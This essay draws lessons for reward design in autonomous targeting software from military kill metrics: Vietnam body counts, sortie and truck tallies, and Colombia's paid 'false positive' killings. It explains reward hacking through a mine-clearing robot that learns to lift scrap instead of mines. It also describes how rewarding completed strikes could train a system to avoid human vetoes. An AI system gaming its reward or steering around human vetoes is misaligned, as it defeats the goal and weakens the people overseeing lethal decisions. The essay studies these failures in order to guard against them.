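# Lessons from military kill metrics for reward design in autonomous targeting systems

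## What kill metrics and reward functions have in common

A kill metric is a count of enemies killed or targets destroyed that an army uses to judge, rank or supply its units. The best-known example is the body count of the Vietnam War, though armies counted enemy dead long before then and still do. In machine learning, a reward function is the rule that scores what a learning system does, and training changes the system to raise that score. In both cases, people replace a goal that is hard to measure with a number, then reward whoever or whatever raises it. Militaries now use software to find targets and, in some weapons, to choose and attack them. If a score for kills shapes that software, or the careers of the people who supervise it, the score may also affect how readily anyone stops a strike that should not happen.

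### Why armies count

A commander far from the fighting has to rely on reports to judge whether it is going well. In a war with a front line, much of this can be judged from a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, starts from Normandy in 1944, where American commanders could follow the number of troops ashore, the territory they held and the number of Germans killed or captured. When the advance stalled among the Norman hedgerows, they measured progress in hedgerows. Gaining ground can also be a misleading measure. In September 1918, American officers congratulated themselves on clearing the St Mihiel salient in France, although prisoners' accounts suggested that the Germans had been withdrawing anyway.

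When a war has no front line to show progress, armies look for other measures, and the demand for them often comes from people further from the fighting. In March 2009 President Obama promised "clear metrics" for the war in Afghanistan, and The Washington Times (2009) wrote that Congress wanted ways to judge whether the war deserved more money.

Headquarters also tend to prefer things they can add up. Ben Connable, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, found this preference in the American assessments of both Vietnam and Afghanistan. A review of his 2012 book, *Embracing the Fog of War*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly shows how adding up figures can lose information. More roadside bombs may mean that a beaten enemy is making a last effort in one hamlet, but that insurgents are establishing themselves in the next. The total for the two hamlets has no clear meaning, however carefully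 the bombs are counted. The political scientist Scott Gartner, on whom Daddis draws, calls the few figures that an organisation ends up relying on its "dominant indicators". He thinks organisations rely on them because a modern battlefield yields more information than anyone can take in.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Enemy dead can be a proxy for winning, and exam results for learning. A proxy may track its goal well for years and then stop because people have started to aim at the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reprints his original wording. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern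 later wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which is the version of Goodhart's law most people know.

Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that the body count would have remained a useful sign of progress if the American command in Vietnam could have gathered it in total secrecy. It stopped being useful because the people who collected it were also judged on it. They could misreport the count, or change what they did so that the true figure rose. Better record-keeping helps only against the misreporting.

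Suppose engineers train a robot to clear mines from a road. They cannot easily measure how safe the road is, so they give the robot one point for each metal object it lifts. The road holds ten mines and hundreds of nails and shell splinters. A mine takes thirty minutes to lift, and a nail or splinter takes one. In an early five-hour shift, the robot digs wherever its detector reads strongest and lifts nine mines and thirty pieces of scrap, for 39 points. Training then favours whatever earns more points per shift. By the end of training, the robot spends the whole shift lifting scrap, which earns it 300 points but clears no mines.

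Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at the goal it was meant to stand for. Nobody in the example has falsified anything, and the count of metal objects is exact. In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) raises a similar worry about the points that Ukrainian drone units earn for verified strikes and exchange for equipment. Units may choose targets that earn many points but matter little, or send several drones at one target, while reconnaissance, repair and resupply get less attention.

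Experiments have shown the effect in trained systems. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied programs that try actions and learn from the reward each one brings. Across a wide range of environments and reward functions, they found that optimising an imperfect proxy harder often lowered performance on the true objective after some critical point. The proxy can be a good guide up to that point, so early tests can miss the problem, and a system that does well in one may do worse after more training on the same reward. The experiments used abstract decision problems, so they support the general mechanism but do not predict how any particular weapon will behave.

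### The steps of a strike decision

Soldiers call the steps that lead to an attack the "kill chain", or the detect-to-engage sequence. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes one that went wrong. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to engage. They fired on the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, and the platoon learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call.

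Software can now take part in every step of a strike, from detecting and identifying a target to deciding whether to attack, striking, and assessing the result. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), traces how the US military has automated one function after another since the Second World War. The opportunities for a person to veto a particular strike before it happens vary from step to step.

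| Step | What software can do | Where a person can veto |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick objects out of radar, sonar or video and follow them | A person can dismiss an object, though nobody has yet proposed a strike |
| Identify | Compare the object with a library of approved targets, or label it from learned patterns | A person can reject the label |
| Decide | Rank targets, suggest a weapon, or select a target outright | A person can refuse the strike; this is the main point of veto |
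| Strike | Time the shot and steer the weapon | A person can abort only if the weapon allows it and the link to it still works |
| Assess | Help to check footage against the claimed result and keep the tally | Nowhere, because the strike has happened |

A kill metric comes from the last step of targeting, after the strike it records. It can therefore only influence the next strike, when somebody identifies a target and decides whether to attack it.

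Designers can build in the veto in two ways. With a person "in the loop", the system waits for that person's approval before it strikes. With a person "on the loop", the system strikes on its own unless the person watching it intervenes.

Neither design guarantees a correct decision. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, but he still argues that in close ground combat a machine should inform the decision and a person should make it. CNAS puts more weight on human error. It cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people had made most of those errors. The veto adds a further check by someone who can answer for the result. Ramos, for example, immediately told his commander that he had made the decision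 and was responsible for it.

### Three kinds of targeting software

An autonomous targeting system is software that finds, selects or engages targets and carries out some steps without a human decision. The term means little unless the reader knows which steps those are.

A decision-support tool gathers sensor feeds, marks possible targets and perhaps ranks them, but a person decides whether to fire. The US military's Maven Smart System, built to give commanders a shared picture for intelligence and targeting, can serve as an example. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues that governments should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator. The software would then make the lethal decision, whatever drone or missile carried it out.

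The Pentagon uses the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons that guide themselves to a target a person has chosen. The American "Fido" torpedo was already homing in on the sound of German submarines in 1943. A recent example is Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path even after losing the radio signal.

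The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. The definition includes weapons whose operators can override them, such as the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems in their automatic modes. It also covers the CAPTOR, an American mine of 1979 that lay on the deep seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one. CAPTOR posed little risk to civilians because it ignored surface ships and there was nothing civilian at that depth. A drone over a town has no such safeguards. It is unclear how far anyone has got with autonomous drones. Just Security describes Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as reportedly able to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, but says in the same passage that no one has fielded true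 end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that American definitions of autonomous weapons rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. A policy change could remove that requirement without any change to the aircraft.

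Keeping a person able to intervene also has drawbacks, even where no score is involved. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a loitering weapon meant to hunt for hidden missile launchers, but never fielded it because Pentagon leaders feared it would hit the wrong targets as its searches grew longer and wider. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would also have raised the weapon's price and given an enemy something new to attack.

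### Where the comparison with soldiers holds

It is not obvious that the effects of kill metrics on soldiers predict what a similar reward would do to a trained system. Soldiers respond to a count because they want promotion or better supplies and fear punishment, and they generally know that raising the count is not the purpose of the war. A trained system need not want or fear anything to respond to a reward. Training varies its behaviour and strengthens the variations that score well, so the system ends up with whatever behaviour the reward function scores highly.

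In the road example, a human crew on the same piece rate would also come to favour the scrap, because it pays better by the hour. That lesson applies to machines as well as people. But the crew might also bring nails from home or write down a higher figure, since they understand who is paying them and for what. The robot would learn to do such things only if it could affect the tally during training and doing so raised its score. If the crew were soldiers, the threat of a court martial might restrain them, but the robot has no equivalent unless the designers write a penalty into the reward. Some targeting software never receives a reward for kills at all. If a program has learned to recognise tanks from labelled pictures, we can learn rather little about it from the history of body counts, though we may learn a good deal about the officers who use it.

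Human oversight can therefore weaken in two ways. The first is through the machine's training objective. If training rewards completed strikes and gives nothing for a strike that a person called off, each veto lowers the score, and training will tend to favour behaviour that meets with fewer vetoes. The second is through the performance targets that an organisation sets for the people who work with the machine. Even if a decision-support tool has learned only to label pictures, its operators may find that each refusal counts against them when a superior compares strike totals. The military record applies directly to this second danger, which can arise without any learning system. For the first, the record offers an analogy, which holds only as far as the mechanism is the same.

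## Vietnam: counting bodies, sorties and trucks

From 1965 the United States fought in South Vietnam largely by attrition, trying to kill or capture enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. General William Westmoreland, who ran the war from the Saigon headquarters of Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), hoped to reach a "crossover point", after which the enemy's forces would shrink. Counting enemy dead made sense for this purpose, because MACV had to compare enemy losses with the number of men the North could recruit, train and send south. As Askonas points out, the Americans went badly wrong in judging the North's capacity to replace its losses. They underestimated the losses the enemy would accept, and how far the enemy could limit those losses by declining to fight.

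Although the strategy did not require it, commanders also used the body count to judge units and the officers who led them. This second use caused most of the trouble on the ground. In the air war, where nobody could count bodies, commanders counted flights and trucks instead.

### Padding the count

An Army officer in Vietnam usually held a field command for six or twelve months. Rebuilding a district or winning its people over to the government took longer, so an officer who spent his tour on either had little to show when his superiors evaluated him. The body count was the one figure he could reliably raise in that time. Askonas describes units that went on unnecessary missions and units that counted the same dead twice.

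In the 1970s Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, surveyed Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Of those who replied, 61 per cent said that the body count was "often inflated".

Even senior commanders gave different figures for enemy deaths in the battle of Dak To, fought in the Central Highlands in November 1967. The official count was 1,644. Westmoreland gave about 1,400 in his memoirs, and another American general, William Rosson, estimated between 1,000 and 1,400. The official count was about 17 per cent higher than Westmoreland's figure and 64 per cent higher than Rosson's lowest.

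The error may have been smaller across the whole war. Given what historians now know of North Vietnamese losses, Askonas doubts that the American total was out by more than 15 or 20 per cent. He reasons that small infantry patrols inflated their counts most, but that artillery and bombing accounted for the largest group of recorded deaths, which were assessed more carefully. Kinnard's survey is compatible with this estimate because he asked generals whether inflation was common, not how large it was.

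Still, a total can be roughly right because two errors cancel. Units missed enemy dead whose comrades had carried them away, and counted people who had never been enemy soldiers. An auditor who checked only the total would have found little wrong.

### Who counted as an enemy

Major General Julian Ewell commanded the 9th Infantry Division in the Mekong Delta from February 1968 to April 1969. Nearly six million people lived in the delta, and State Department officials had worried about sending large numbers of American troops into such a crowded area. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the division carried out Operation Speedy Express. It reported 10,899 enemy dead and 267 Americans killed, a ratio of 41 to one, compared with the usual American claim of about ten to one.

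*A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008) reconstructs the operation from Army archives, interviews with veterans and the notes of two Newsweek reporters. Its main witness is a soldier who wrote to Westmoreland in May 1970 and signed himself "Concerned Sergeant". The sergeant knew of no order to shoot civilians, but he said commanders had ordered the men to produce a big body count and kept pressing them for it. He wrote that the men shot anyone who ran. A helicopter crew would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, then take his running as proof that he was an enemy and kill him.

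Major William Taylor, another of Turse's witnesses, was flying over rice paddies with Colonel Ira Hunt, a brigade commander and later Ewell's chief of staff, when the door gunner opened fire. Hunt said they had just killed two Viet Cong and reported them for the body count. Taylor had seen no weapons or ground fire and asked how Hunt could tell. Hunt replied that they were wearing black pyjamas. Taylor said he had thought farm workers wore those too, but Hunt told him they did not in that area. The same officer had picked out the targets, judged them to be Viet Cong and recorded the kills, all from the air within a few minutes.

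Some men objected. The sergeant described an artillery observer who told his company commander that he could not fire into a village because the map marked it as populated. The battalion commander swore at the company commander over the radio and declared that the unit was in contact with the enemy. The sergeant, who was there, said it was not, but the observer fired. He still had the right to refuse, but the declaration of contact removed his grounds for refusing under the rule, and he wanted the battalion commander to stop pressuring him. Robert Gard, who commanded the division's artillery, remembered telling Ewell that he thought it unwise to shell a village from which mortars had fired. A senior officer could probably make that argument more easily than a forward observer could.

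The sergeant's letter impressed the Army's acting general counsel, R. Kenley Webster, enough that he asked a Vietnam veteran to conduct an internal review. The reviewer wrote that Vietnam could make or destroy an officer's career. He thought that if commanders also tied rest periods, leave and medals to the body count, soldiers could hardly resist the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy.

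Hunt denied all this. He told Turse in 2006 that he found it unbelievable that people would shoot innocent civilians just to increase a body count, and he and Ewell had written in 1974 that they were never obsessed with the body count. These denials concern motive, which much of the evidence does not depend on. If nobody corrects them, gunners who sincerely believe every running man is a guerrilla will kill the same people as gunners trying to raise the count, and a commander who wants a high count has little reason to correct them.

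The number of civilians among the dead remains uncertain. The sergeant wrote that his brigade's four battalions killed 1,200 to 1,500 people a month. The whole division, with ten infantry battalions, claimed about 1,800 a month during Speedy Express, so his figure is probably too high unless his brigade did most of the killing. He added that even if he was only a tenth right, that still meant 120 to 150 murders a month. An American official told the Newsweek reporters that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians, and the Army's inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of these casualties were deaths and units reported them all as enemy dead, civilians made up 46 to 64 per cent of the body count.

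### Bodies and weapons

An auditor could have found grounds for suspicion in the division's own reports, without visiting the Delta. The division counted 10,899 bodies but captured only 748 weapons, or 14.6 bodies for each weapon.

Guerrillas in the Delta were well armed, so a dead one should usually have left a weapon behind. Weapons were also harder to invent than bodies. The sergeant explained that a unit had to hand in any rifle it reported capturing, so units that were short of rifles wrote that the missing ones had been destroyed by bullets or had fallen into a canal or paddy. They gave these explanations even in the dry season, when many canals and all the paddies were dry.

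The ratio has innocent explanations too. When Newsweek asked about it in 1971, MACV confirmed that helicopters had inflicted a high percentage of the casualties and that a high percentage had occurred at night. Helicopter crews firing at night would seldom land to collect weapons. MACV also thought that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas. If every enemy killed had a weapon and the division recovered one weapon in five, its 748 weapons would correspond to 3,740 armed enemies, leaving more than 7,000 bodies unexplained. At one weapon in ten, about 3,400 would be unexplained. For all the dead to have been armed enemies, the division must have recovered fewer than seven weapons for every hundred people it killed.

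The test therefore cannot be used to count civilian deaths, but it can help an auditor decide which units to investigate, especially if there is something to compare the result with. David Hackworth, who commanded one of the division's battalions, wrote that the division captured fewer weapons per enemy killed than any other in Vietnam. He was not a neutral witness, since the sergeant's letters also complain about him. Major Edwin Deagle analysed the division's statistics and found that one of its ten battalions had captured 40 per cent of the weapons. Differences in terrain and enemy could hardly explain that. An auditor would have started with the battalions that reported many bodies but few captured weapons.

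Louis Janowski, an American adviser in the Delta, had flown on another set of helicopter patrols, known as Phantom, and had evacuated many wounded old people and children. In an internal report of 1970, he judged that where 8 per cent of the population was Viet Cong, about 8 per cent of the people killed were Viet Cong. He had no survey to support this. If he was right, the crews identified enemies no better than if they had picked people at random, and their body count mostly measured how many people had been within range.

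In 1971 Alex Shimkin, who worked for Newsweek and spoke Vietnamese, noticed the ratio of reported kills to captured weapons in MACV's own documents. He and his bureau chief, Kevin Buckley, then went to the Delta to interview survivors and read hospital records. At one provincial hospital they found that American firepower had wounded 76 per cent of the 1,882 injured civilians treated during the operation. Ewell had left the division in April 1969, when the Army promoted him to a larger command while Speedy Express was still going on.

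### Counting flights

Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, ran from March 1965 to the end of October 1968. Its purpose was to make the North stop supporting the war in the South, or at least to make that support harder. Aircrews could not observe either effect from the cockpit, but headquarters could count sorties (single flights by single aircraft) every day.

The Air Force and the Navy both flew attack sorties over North Vietnam. Because Washington feared Chinese intervention, it kept the Air Force's heavy B-52 bombers away from most of the North. Without them, according to the official Air Force history *To Hanoi and Back*, the Air Force had little unique to offer. Navy fighters could take off from carriers in the Gulf of Tonkin and reach much of the country without refuelling. The two services were doing the same work, so anyone in Washington could compare their output.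 By the end of the campaign, the Air Force had flown 153,784 attack sorties and the Navy and Marines 152,399, a gap of less than one per cent, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The similar totals do not prove that the services were competing, since an even allocation of missions would produce the same result.

Better evidence comes from the carriers. Fey's staff college thesis, *The Effects of Leadership on Carrier Air Wing Sixteen's Loss Rates* (2006), describes commanders ordered to fly every sortie allotted to them, even in marginal weather or when they had no real targets. During a bomb shortage, six aircraft would each carry one bomb, although a single aircraft could have carried all six. The report to headquarters then showed six sorties instead of one. Fey found no mention of a shortage on the Oriskany, the carrier he studied, so this part of his account concerns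 the wider campaign. For the Oriskany, he cites a memoir by the pilot Wynn Foster, who wrote that by November 1965 daily sortie production seemed to have become an end in itself.

The practice led to deaths as well as wasted fuel. Tilford's *Setup*, a critical history of the air war, gives 128,000 sorties and 318 aircraft lost over the North in 1966, or about 2.5 losses per thousand sorties. At that rate, sending six aircraft to drop six bombs would, on average, lose six times as many aircraft as sending one to drop all six. The loss rate had been about 3.1 per thousand in 1965, so it improved in 1966 even as total losses nearly doubled. Extra flights carrying almost nothing would have lowered the number of aircraft lost per sortie if they were safer than average, while raising the number lost per bomb delivered.

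Washington's guidelines also limited pilots to one and a half sorties a day, but the carriers exceeded this limit. When Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara visited the Oriskany in October 1966, one of his first questions was how many sorties its pilots flew each day. The captain answered two. McNamara asked why they were exceeding the guideline, and did not like the reply that the ship had too few pilots for its missions. The captain had to exceed the limit to fly all the missions headquarters had assigned.

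Meanwhile the bombing was not having the effect that the sortie count was supposed to measure. McNamara told the president that autumn that monthly attack sorties had tripled since the end of 1965. He added that the roads through North Vietnam and Laos would remain adequate for communist forces in the South even if the bombing cut the roads' capacity by a third and the fighting doubled. The Jasons, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, found that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war at its current level. Tilford notes that the generals responded to such findings by asking for more targets and more sorties. Flying more raised the sortie count whether or not the bombing worked, so the count could not show that the bombing was failing.

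### Counting trucks

In 1968 the focus of the bombing shifted to southern Laos. North Vietnam sent men and supplies south through the forests there along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, tracks and rivers. Between late 1968 and the spring of 1972 the Air Force attacked the trail in seven campaigns called Commando Hunt, relying on a surveillance system code-named Igloo White.

*Automated Warfare Is Nothing New* (Gordon, 2022) explains how the system worked. Aircraft dropped sensors into the jungle that picked up sound, ground vibration or the smell of urine. Other aircraft circling above relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where operators used two IBM computers to turn them into target coordinates. North Vietnamese troops learned to fool the sensors with buckets of urine and recordings of truck engines.

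Gordon's statement that the computers decided where and when to drop the bombs fits only part of the system. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, shows that the centre often just advised gunships and spotter pilots where traffic was moving, and the crews then searched for trucks themselves. In a technique called Commando Bolt, however, crews attacked at night using coordinates worked out from the sensors. Machines had taken over much of the detection and tracking, but people still flew the aircraft, released the weapons and reported the results.

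Those reports were weakest for the attacks that relied most on the machines. CHECO, the Air Force's wartime history programme, recorded 2,586 sensor-based strikes on moving trucks between October 1970 and April 1971, in which crews reported destroying 338 trucks. Analysts thought the figures were conservative but had no other measure of what the strikes achieved. Air Force General Alton Slay later said he did not think anyone could prove that Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

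Most of the claims came from elsewhere, mainly from AC-130 gunships, whose crews hunted trucks with infrared sensors and low-light television. For the 1970–71 dry season the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, claimed 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged, and credited the AC-130s with 12,741 of them. When crews videotaped their attacks, interpreters could confirm at most half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy the truck. Some of the unconfirmed hits were doubtless real, because fires and explosions often blinded the cameras. The centre at Nakhon Phanom estimated that only about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. If that estimate and the claimed total were both right, the Air Force had hit the equivalent of the whole fleet six times in about seven months.

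Officers disagreed about whether to believe the reported truck kills. Nalty quotes a wing commander who insisted his crews claimed a kill only if the truck blew up or burned. The commander of another special operations unit said spotter pilots were telling commanders "what they want to hear".

Intelligence analysts in Washington had been discounting pilots' claims for years. According to the CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* (1967), the agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency had agreed to count as lost 75 per cent of the trucks that pilots reported destroyed and 25 per cent of those they reported damaged, to allow for mistakes, double counting and repairs. The memorandum responded to an ambassador who thought that the trail's trucks would be gone by the end of the year. Pilots had just reported a month in which they needed six sorties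 for each truck destroyed or damaged, against 24 over the previous ten months. The analysts thought that good weather and heavier traffic explained some of the improvement. They could not explain why pilots had suddenly classed nearly three quarters of their hits as "destroyed", when the usual share was about half, and suspected that pilots might have changed their criterion.

A fixed discount cannot correct for that kind of change, or for pressure applied before the report is written. Lieutenant Dick Wyman, a Navy pilot, returned from a strike over the North and said he had seen about ten trucks and destroyed three before smoke hid the rest. According to Fey, the officer debriefing him replied that the admiral's staff would never accept anything so vague, and proposed reporting five destroyed and three damaged. Under the analysts' rule, that report would have counted as four and a half trucks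 lost, 50 percent more than Wyman had claimed.

By 1972 the analysts had a better check on truck losses. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) estimates how many trucks the North had at the start, how many it imported and how many it had left. Because North Vietnam got its trucks from abroad, those three figures set an approximate limit on how many it could have lost.

| North Vietnam's trucks, 1965–71 | Fewest losses | Most losses |
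|---|---|---|
| Held in the early years of the war | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Plus estimated imports | 36,400 | 36,400 |
| Minus held in early 1972 | 23,000 | 18,000 |
| **Implied losses from all causes** | **23,400** | **30,400** |

Over the same seven years, pilots reported 54,319 trucks destroyed and 26,816 damaged. After the discount, that comes to about 47,500 lost. North Vietnam finished 1971 with about twice as many trucks as it had in the early years of the war. If the discounted figure had been right, it would have had almost none. The CIA analysts cautioned that their import figures might be too low, and the figure for 1971 was preliminary. But for the discounted claims to be right, real imports would have had to be at least 47 per cent higher than the estimate. The implied losses also include every truck that crashed or wore out, so aircraft must have destroyed fewer than that.

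Even an exact count of burned-out trucks would have been a poor measure of the campaign's success, which depended on how much cargo reached the South. The Soviet Union, China and their allies supplied the trucks, and the CIA saw no sign that they had ever refused a request. Drivers abandoned their vehicles when they had to, and survived to drive others. The Air Force's own experts disagreed widely about how much cargo got through. Soon after the 1970–71 season, the Seventh Air Force reported that all but 11.7 per cent of the cargo entering Laos had been destroyed or used up on the way. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later put the share that got through at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had run the Pentagon research office that analysed the war, concluded that more than two thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan,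 the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, thought that bombing could hold up perhaps 10 to 15 per cent. Keegan's and Thayer's estimates covered different seasons from the other two, but the weather and the road network did not change enough to explain so wide a range.

Reported truck kills could also rise while other signs of damage fell. In October 1970 Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, asked for an estimate of the supplies destroyed in the recent rainy season. CIA analysts (1970) replied that reported truck kills had risen by about 25 per cent from the previous year. Secondary explosions and fires, which usually accounted for most of the estimated supply losses, had fallen by 25 per cent, and fighter-bombers had flown about half as many attack sorties. The analysts concluded that the supply losses were small.

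The bombing may still have had some effect. Colonel Herman Gilster, who had analysed operations for the Seventh Air Force, argued that the flow of supplies fell sharply in the last campaigns, and that North Vietnam may have invaded the South in March 1972 because its stocks there were running down. His evidence consists of estimates, but they are estimates of cargo, which is the right quantity to measure.

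### Whether more metrics would have helped

Askonas, drawing on Daddis's history, disputes the familiar account that MACV was too fixated on the body count to understand the war. MACV collected more than 180 metrics, including the Hamlet Evaluation System, which tried to grade the government's control of the countryside hamlet by hamlet. Mainframe computers in Saigon processed the data day and night. Westmoreland knew that the body count had limits and did not rely on it heavily. The worst distortion arose further down the chain of command, in field units.

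This argument is largely persuasive for the ground war. Ewell's division is an extreme case of what Askonas describes. Ewell's methods infuriated the Americans in charge of winning over the Delta, because they undid years of work. The argument fits the air war less well, because the demand for numbers there came from admirals' staffs and service leaders, and the Seventh Air Force, itself a headquarters, issued some of the least believable results. The defence of MACV also has a problem. If its generals understood what was wrong with the body count, they could have stopped rewarding it. When the Army promoted Ewell, ambitious officers in Vietnam could conclude that high body counts helped their careers.

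MACV tracked 180 metrics, so it had already tried the usual remedy for a bad metric, which is to add others so that no single number dominates. Its staff could not make sense of the results because, without a settled strategy, they could not tell which metrics mattered most. The extra metrics also did little to restrain officers in the field. A battalion commander with six months to impress his general will work on whatever he can improve in that time and whatever the general asks about, and a longer list does not change which metrics a battalion can improve quickly.

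Additional metrics can also be biased in the same direction as the first. According to Just Security, MACV officials systematically undercounted Viet Cong militia to show progress. Overcounting enemy dead and undercounting surviving fighters both made the crossover point look closer, so the two counts would have seemed to agree even though neither was accurate.

The claims were exposed by people outside the chain of command, who compared them with quantities that were hard to fake or that the people making the claims did not collect. Shimkin compared body counts with captured weapons, and the CIA compared truck kills with imports and remaining stocks. Video can provide a similar check on single strikes, as it now does in Ukraine, though the gunship tapes show that a camera may miss the outcome.

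A check like this works only as long as nobody is rewarded for passing it. If Ewell had judged his battalions by their ratio of bodies to weapons, they could have improved it by killing fewer unarmed people, but it would have been easier to plant rifles or leave unarmed dead out of their reports. To keep such a measure reliable, an army has to use it to decide where to send investigators, and not to decide promotions.

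In June 1970 Webster passed the internal review of the sergeant's letter to the Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, and recommended that Resor raise it with Westmoreland and Creighton Abrams, who by then commanded in Vietnam. Turse found that Resor and Abrams discussed the allegations, but no investigation followed. More than a year later the Army's criminal investigators tentatively identified the sergeant, but there is no record that they contacted him. The case was closed in September 1971 at a meeting with senior Army officials.

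## Colombia: what rewards for killings did to civilians and to the courts

American officers in Vietnam won promotion, and their men won leave and medals, partly by reporting enemy dead. The Colombian government went further between 2003 and 2008 by putting payments for dead guerrillas in writing. In the same years, soldiers killed thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these deaths "false positives". The soldiers usually knew that their victims were not guerrillas, so most of these deaths were not false positives in the statistical sense. Because the killings took place across the country, under different commanders and courts, economists have been able to study which conditions made them more common.

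### What the army paid for

Álvaro Uribe won the presidency in 2002, after peace talks with the FARC, one of the two largest guerrilla groups, collapsed. He enlarged the army and gave it stronger incentives to fight. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020), an economic study of the killings, describes these incentives.

The defence ministry's secret Directive 29 of November 2005, which later leaked to the press, listed payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups, seizing weapons and passing on information. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some collected it. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit on rewards for lower-ranking guerrillas. An operation could qualify even if no superior had authorised it beforehand, and soldiers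 could justify a killing with intelligence that arrived afterwards.

Guerrilla leaders were well known to the press and the public, so a unit could hardly claim to have killed one who was still alive. Few people could say whether a dead young man in a remote district had been a guerrilla foot soldier. The directive therefore set no limit on the number of payments for the kills that were easiest to fake. A presidential decree of May 2006 offered much larger bonuses, up to twelve months' salary, for operations of "national importance", but these went to very senior people and needed the president's signature. Acemoglu and colleagues do not hold these bonuses directly responsible for the killing of civilians.

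Other, informal rewards grew soon after Uribe took office. They included leave, medals, training courses and promotion. One soldier told Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, that a killing earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays. Another described a sergeant who won a trip to the United States for a human rights course and continued as before when he returned. In June 2026 a retired general who had commanded the army's Seventh Brigade confirmed that he had handed out a hundred commendations for irregular kills, according to Semana's *Falsos positivos* (2026).

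### How soldiers made a killing count

On 15 July 2003 Carlos Arturo Cáceres was on his way to see his newborn son when soldiers from the army's La Popa battalion stopped him. Paramilitaries guiding the patrol had falsely accused him of belonging to the FARC. The soldiers killed him and reported him as a rebel killed in combat, though there had been no fight. The news site Justice Info tells his story in *Colonel Mejía's conviction and the countdown for transitional justice*.

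In many other cases nobody had accused the victim of anything. Soldiers typically picked marginalized people, such as petty criminals, homeless people and the mentally ill, and abducted them or lured them to remote places. They then killed them and put weapons on the bodies. One soldier, who had witnessed as many as 25 cases, said units bought these weapons illegally or kept them from earlier seizures without registering them.

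In the Mekong Delta, the shortage of captured weapons had helped show that the body count could not be trusted. Comparing weapons with bodies would not have worked in Colombia, where soldiers planted weapons on the people they killed and Directive 29 authorized payments for weapons too. The soldiers were sometimes careless when they staged the bodies. Photographs that the magazine Semana published in 2010 showed one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another with an ammunition magazine inside his boot. But these mistakes could expose a unit only if an investigator looked at the body and was willing to act on what he saw.

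The same unit often chose the victim, killed him, declared him a guerrilla and produced the evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the economist Canice Prendergast's rule against paying for performance when the same person diagnoses the problem and cures it. They give the example of the American retailer Sears, which paid its car mechanics by results and found that they were persuading customers to buy repairs their cars didn't need. Colonel Hunt had been in a similar position when he flew over the Mekong Delta, though he may have believed what he reported.

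Comparing the national totals with estimates of guerrilla strength could have shown that the totals were wrong, without any examination of individual deaths. Official figures for 2002 to 2007 implied that more than 50,000 guerrillas had died, surrendered or been taken prisoner, although estimates at the time put their strength at around 15,000. Recruitment could explain part of the gap. The CIA had used the same kind of comparison to test American claims about North Vietnamese trucks.

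The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a tribunal that Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement, has measured how much of the kill count was false for some units. It examined a representative sample of the kills that 19 military units on the Caribbean coast reported between 2002 and 2008. According to JEP (2025), 604 of the 796 deaths in the sample, or about 76 per cent, were unlawful, so the count for these units consisted mostly of murders. The share was probably lower in the army as a whole, because the tribunal had singled out this region for investigation.

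### A model of the officer's choice

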